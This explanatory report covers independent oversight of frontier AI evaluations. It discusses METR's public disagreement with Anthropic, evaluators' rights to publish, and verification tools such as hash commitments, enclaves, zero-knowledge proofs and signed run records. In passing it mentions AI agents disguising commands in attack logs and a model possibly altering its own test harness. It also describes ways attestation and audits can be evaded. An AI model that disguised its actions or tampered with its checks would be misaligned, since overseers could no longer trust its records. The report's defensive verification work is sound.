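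On the same day, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

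McCandlish replied that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands relative to its policy. So METR could disagree publicly, but only Anthropic could decide whether to change its verdict.

### Who can publish, and who can compel a correction?

The rights that outsiders have had in practice vary widely:

| Arrangement | Freedom to publish a disagreement |
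|---|---|
| Tests with ordinary public access, such as Vidoc Security's | Complete, but limited to what a customer can test |
| METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR had to sign off on the result |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Yes, subject to redactions, and METR has twice used it |
| METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI | Yes, within OpenAI's scope and subject to redactions |
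| Anthropic's lowest tier of access | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic's two higher tiers | Yes, subject to redactions that evaluators can challenge publicly |

Under the terms made public, none of these arrangements lets an evaluator force a developer to correct a claim, though persuasion sometimes works. After its May review, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report. Persuasion also worked on AISLE after Chase Brower's test on patched code, although Brower had no special access.

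Laws and standards have so far focused on who does the checking and how thoroughly. In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a critic can't enforce that pledge. California's AB 1405 provides for a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, but such a report wouldn't by itself oblige a developer to withdraw a score. The EU's Code of Practice covers access and time in more detail, but leaves it to the AI Office, not the evaluators, to take the matter up with a company.

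*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, proposes four assurance levels that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a system, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Charnock and colleagues' access levels instead describe what an evaluator receives. An evaluator with white-box access could still provide weak assurance if the company chose which records to hand over.

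A rating would also need something definite to rate. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026), written in a personal capacity, questions whether the field is ready to talk about verifying and auditing, because companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra is writing about loss of control, where the science is youngest. Scores on a hacking test are more definite, but outsiders depend on the developer for the records, which is the more immediate weakness there. For example, the investigators at OpenAI could ask for missing transcripts only because they had noticed that some were missing.

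## Cryptographic and hardware proofs that an evaluation was run as stated

When evaluators work inside a company or review its records, each side has to trust the other with secrets. A developer doesn't want its model's weights to leave its servers, and an evaluator that sends private test questions to those servers may find that the next model has trained on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem. The model's owner, M, and the evaluator, E, each have a private set of information, P, that they want to keep from the other side, and a required set, R, that they need from it. The problem exists when neither of these overlaps is empty:

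P(M) ∩ R(E) and P(E) ∩ R(M)

Bucknall and colleagues count assurances as information, so an evaluator who needs to be sure that a test used the advertised weights may not need to see them. The evaluator has to verify that the right model ran and that the questions stayed secret. The developer has to verify that the evaluator's code can't copy the weights and that the score came from the agreed test. Outsiders have to verify that the published score belongs to that model and that test. Contracts and promises not to log prompts provide some assurance, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that these measures can't rule out an accidental leak.

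### Committing to a file without showing it

Anthropic used hashes, short strings calculated from files, to commit to documents about unpatched flaws without revealing them. Cryptographers call the published string a commitment. An evaluator could do the same with its forty challenges, publishing their hash in March and the challenges in September. Changing one character would give a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash.

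The hash hides the file only if nobody can guess the contents. If the file contains just the letter B, an outsider can hash every letter of the alphabet and see which hash matches. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this.

A developer can commit to its weights, scoring script and threshold rule in the same way. Committing to the threshold rule takes almost no effort and would let outsiders confirm later that the developer hadn't moved the cutoff after seeing the score. But a commitment doesn't prove that anyone used the file, so outsiders also need evidence connecting the hashes to the run.

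### Running the test in a sealed processor

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor. It encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also holds a secret key, which it uses to sign a statement of what software it has loaded. This signed statement is an attestation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a protocol on it:

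1. The evaluator and a regulator agree on the tasks and the audit code, which includes the scoring.
2. The enclave starts from a public software image and creates two keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt files for the enclave, but only the enclave has the private key to decrypt them.
3. The chip signs a statement containing the public key and hashes of the loaded software. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they expect.
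4. The developer encrypts the weights, the evaluator encrypts the tasks and code, and both upload their files.
5. The enclave decrypts and hashes the files, runs the test in an isolated compartment and produces one overall result.
6. The chip signs a statement tying that result to the hashes of the model, code and tasks, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
7. Outsiders check the signature and compare the score and hashes with the developer's published claim.

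The developer can later serve the model from an enclave too. Each reply then comes with a signed statement that it came from a model with the same hash as the audited one.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It used Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which have no GPU and limited memory, so the team compressed the weights to 4 bits each. The model handled 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for a less compressed version on an ordinary GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, a 48-fold difference. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with a processor without an enclave. At the prototype's speed, a run in the invented intrusion test that used all two million tokens would take almost 13 days. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to perhaps fivefold.

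The compressed model also scored 51.4% on multiple-choice questions, while the GPU version scored 58.9%. In an optional step of the protocol, an enclave compresses the model and signs a statement linking the two versions' hashes. This proves where the compressed model came from, but not that it's equally capable. If a danger threshold fell between the two scores, a valid proof about the compressed model would support the wrong verdict on the GPU version, which is the one customers use.

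### A pilot with a commercial model

In a 2024 pilot, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic tested only GPT-2, on five rows of data. Trask and colleagues later moved to a GPU enclave and a proprietary model, running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one NVIDIA H100 in Google's cloud. They used prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate that no model had seen before, on subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Staff at AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation, graded the answers. A second test used private prompts from Singapore's AI safety institute.

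Both sides may want to hide code as well as data. Trask and colleagues propose a list of basic functions, such as adding two arrays, that can't send anything out of the enclave. A party can hide part of its code if software in the enclave confirms that the hidden part calls only functions on the list. The team couldn't fully apply this to Gemini, because replacing Google's proprietary components would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI accepted a set-up in which it couldn't inspect all the code.

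The pilot shows that two organisations can agree to such a test, but shows little about how well the test works. The paper reports no scores or running times, and takes its figure of under 5% overhead from a 2023 NVIDIA article. People did the grading, so the attestation doesn't cover that layer. Trask and colleagues think the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review, not computing.

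The team says its next step is to support larger models, which need many GPUs working together. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), GPU enclaves do not yet support work spread over several GPUs. Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are working on enclaves for everyday use of their models, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the gap between demonstrations and production systems as still substantial.

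### Who could break the seal?

An enclave replaces trust in the machine's owner with trust in the chip maker. Anyone who obtains a chip's secret key can sign false statements, and outsiders can't inspect the chip's lowest-level software because it is closed source. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to cheat a user. In their pilot, however, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that signed and verified the attestation. They acknowledge that this increases the trust placed in Google. This arrangement removes much of the enclave's benefit for an evaluator who is worried about Google.

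Attackers can sometimes succeed without the chip maker's help. Schnabl and colleagues cite published attacks that observe patterns in encrypted memory, send malicious interrupts to the processor, or make two memory addresses point to the same location. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with updates, and a verifier can refuse an attestation from an outdated version. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA lists "sophisticated physical attacks" among the threats that its H100 protection doesn't cover. That exclusion is serious if the developer under examination hosts the test in its own data centre, because it then has physical access to the chip.

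A neutral host would help. The evaluator could also repeat the audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so readers could choose which signature to trust. But Schnabl and colleagues warn that this weakens secrecy, because breaking any one of the enclaves would expose the weights or the questions.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In an evaluation, the statement might be that a model whose weights have a given hash produced a given answer to a given question. In outline, the developer rewrites the model's calculation as a long list of equations in whole numbers, runs the calculation, and commits to every intermediate value. The verifier then sends random challenges that test all the equations together.

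To see why a few checks can cover millions of equations, let e₁, e₂ and so on be the errors in each equation, all of which should be zero. The verifier picks random multipliers r₁, r₂ and so on, and checks whether

r₁e₁ + r₂e₂ + … = 0

The arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number p, as hours wrap around at 12. If any error is nonzero, the sum has only a 1 in p chance of being zero. Real systems are more elaborate and add random masking so that the values the verifier sees don't reveal the weights.

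Checking a proof takes little computing, but producing one takes a lot, because every multiplication in the model adds to the list of equations. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) found that proving time grows roughly in proportion to the number of equations. Each proof for its nanoGPT, a language model with only 250,000 parameters, took 2,781 seconds, and every generated token needs its own proof. A 100-token answer would therefore take about 77 hours of computing, though several machines could share the work.

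Two systems from November 2026 are far faster. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that Anthropic built with EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, generated proofs for replies from Qwen2.5-32B. The table also includes zkLLM, an earlier system. The times aren't directly comparable because the hardware differs.

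| System | Parameters | Time to produce a proof | Time to check it | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues (2024) | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds for one token | 2.7 seconds | Not given |
| zkLLM (2024) | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one inference | 2.4 seconds | Not given |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds | 41 to 50 times |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, on average | 17 seconds | 72 to 94 times |

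At FlashProve's speed, a developer could prove its model's answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions of 1,024 tokens each in about 2.6 hours on one GPU. That is practical for many quizzes about hazardous knowledge, but not for long agent tests. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) gives the maximum context as 1,024 tokens, whereas the invented intrusion test allows two million tokens per run. Sable handles up to 16,384 tokens, but its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so the system suits only models whose weights are already public.

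Zero-knowledge proofs of this kind also protect only the developer's secrets. The developer has to run the model to create the proof, so it sees the evaluator's questions. An enclave can protect both sides' secrets.

### Is this the model that was tested?

Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer has an incentive to swap model versions if one does better in an audit and another sells better. Evaluators may also test one checkpoint while customers get a stronger one under the same name. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on an AI verification workshop, describes proof of which version is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

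Sending the same prompt to both versions and comparing the replies does not reliably show whether their weights match, because identical weights can give different replies. Computers round after each step of decimal arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00 after rounding, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Different hardware, or a different number of users sharing a GPU, can change the order. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and then the rest of the reply.

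FlashProve and Sable avoid this by proving an integer version of the model, which has exactly one correct result. But the developer then has to serve that version. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model's top choice at every position. This is a compatibility problem, not evidence of model substitution. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. An evaluator would have to test the integer version, since its capabilities may differ from the original's. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to prove ordinary replies with random sampling, but its main result is for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and part of the zero-knowledge argument remains open.

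Statistical checks need less computation and tolerate small differences. In TOPLOC, which Solberg describes, the provider supplies hashes of features of the model's internal values, and a verifier with the model's weights checks whether they are close enough to its own results. MATS, a research training programme, lists a similar method, Activation-DiFR, that detects 4-bit compression almost perfectly from two output tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes committing to the whole calculation but revealing only a sample of it. This takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM.

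Auditors can also check only some requests, as in *IMMACULATE* (2026), which reduces a server's throughput by less than 1%. Like random samples of run records, these spot checks are good at detecting routine cost-cutting but would probably miss a substitution in a single decisive test run.

The same model weights can behave differently with another system prompt or safeguard. Microsoft's enclave service attests to the approved runtime and system prompt as well as the model, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). A hash mismatch proves that something changed, but not whether the change was a trivial update or a dangerous new capability.

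### What a valid proof covers

| Method | Layers it can secure | What outsiders still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | Any file, including tasks, weights, scoring script and threshold rule | That the evaluator used the file |
| Enclave | Everything that runs inside it, from the prompt to aggregation | The chip maker, and whoever has physical access |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights and inference, and scoring if the developer includes it in the proof | That the proof software has no serious bugs |
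| Model-identity check | Weights behind a public interface | The error rates of the statistical method, if it uses one |
| Signed run records | Every layer the log describes, against later changes | That the log was accurate when the evaluator signed it |

A hacking test would be harder to secure than a quiz because the scaffold and the target machine also affect the score, so both would have to run in attested environments. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would halt if a model altered its own harness, because the hash would no longer match. But they also say that the chip hashes software as it loads, so it might not detect a change the model made after that.

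Even if every layer is secure, the proof establishes only that particular code ran on particular weights and gave a particular result. In the invented intrusion test, six victims' web servers never started. An enclave would still sign the score of 18 out of 40, and any outsider who checked the signature would find it valid. The proof also wouldn't show that a judge model graded accurately, that two weeks of elicitation were enough, or that solving half the challenges was a sensible threshold.

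These proofs also don't prevent selective publication. Trask and colleagues cite a developer that tested 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and published only the best. A developer that wants to avoid safeguards could do the reverse and publish a valid proof for its weakest checkpoint. To prevent this, the public log has to include every audit, and outsiders have to check that the hash belongs to the model on sale.

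### Signed run records

A simpler method protects the run records. As soon as a run ends, the harness hashes its record together with the previous record's hash, so that the records form a chain. The evaluator signs the latest hash and sends it to a regulator or a public log. Anyone who later edits or deletes a record changes every hash after it. The evaluator also has to register each run before it starts, so that outsiders can spot missing records. If the evaluator registers 200 runs, they can expect 200 records. The method needs no special hardware and adds negligible computation.

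Complete records are often more useful to a critic than a perfect proof of the score. South and colleagues discuss this choice for their own system, which can publish every output or only a proven total. With the outputs, an auditor can look for problems that nobody planned to measure, such as a face-recognition model whose good average hides poor accuracy for some groups. However, someone could also use the outputs to train a copycat model. In the intrusion test, an auditor could find the six dead servers from the signed records but not from a proof of the 45%.

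A signature doesn't show that a record was accurate when it was signed. A developer could invent outputs and then sign them, and signing the logs of the Hugging Face attack would have preserved the commands as OpenAI's agents had disguised them. The recording software therefore has to be outside the agent's control. An enclave could add protection by running the test and signing the records as it produces them. The developer could then keep the records private and, if an outsider disputes one challenge, release only the record of that challenge and the hashes needed to check its place in the chain.

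Signing is useless if nobody keeps the records. noze reports that Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models for other companies, does not log model calls by default, so an evaluator who wants a signed history there has to turn on logging before the first run.
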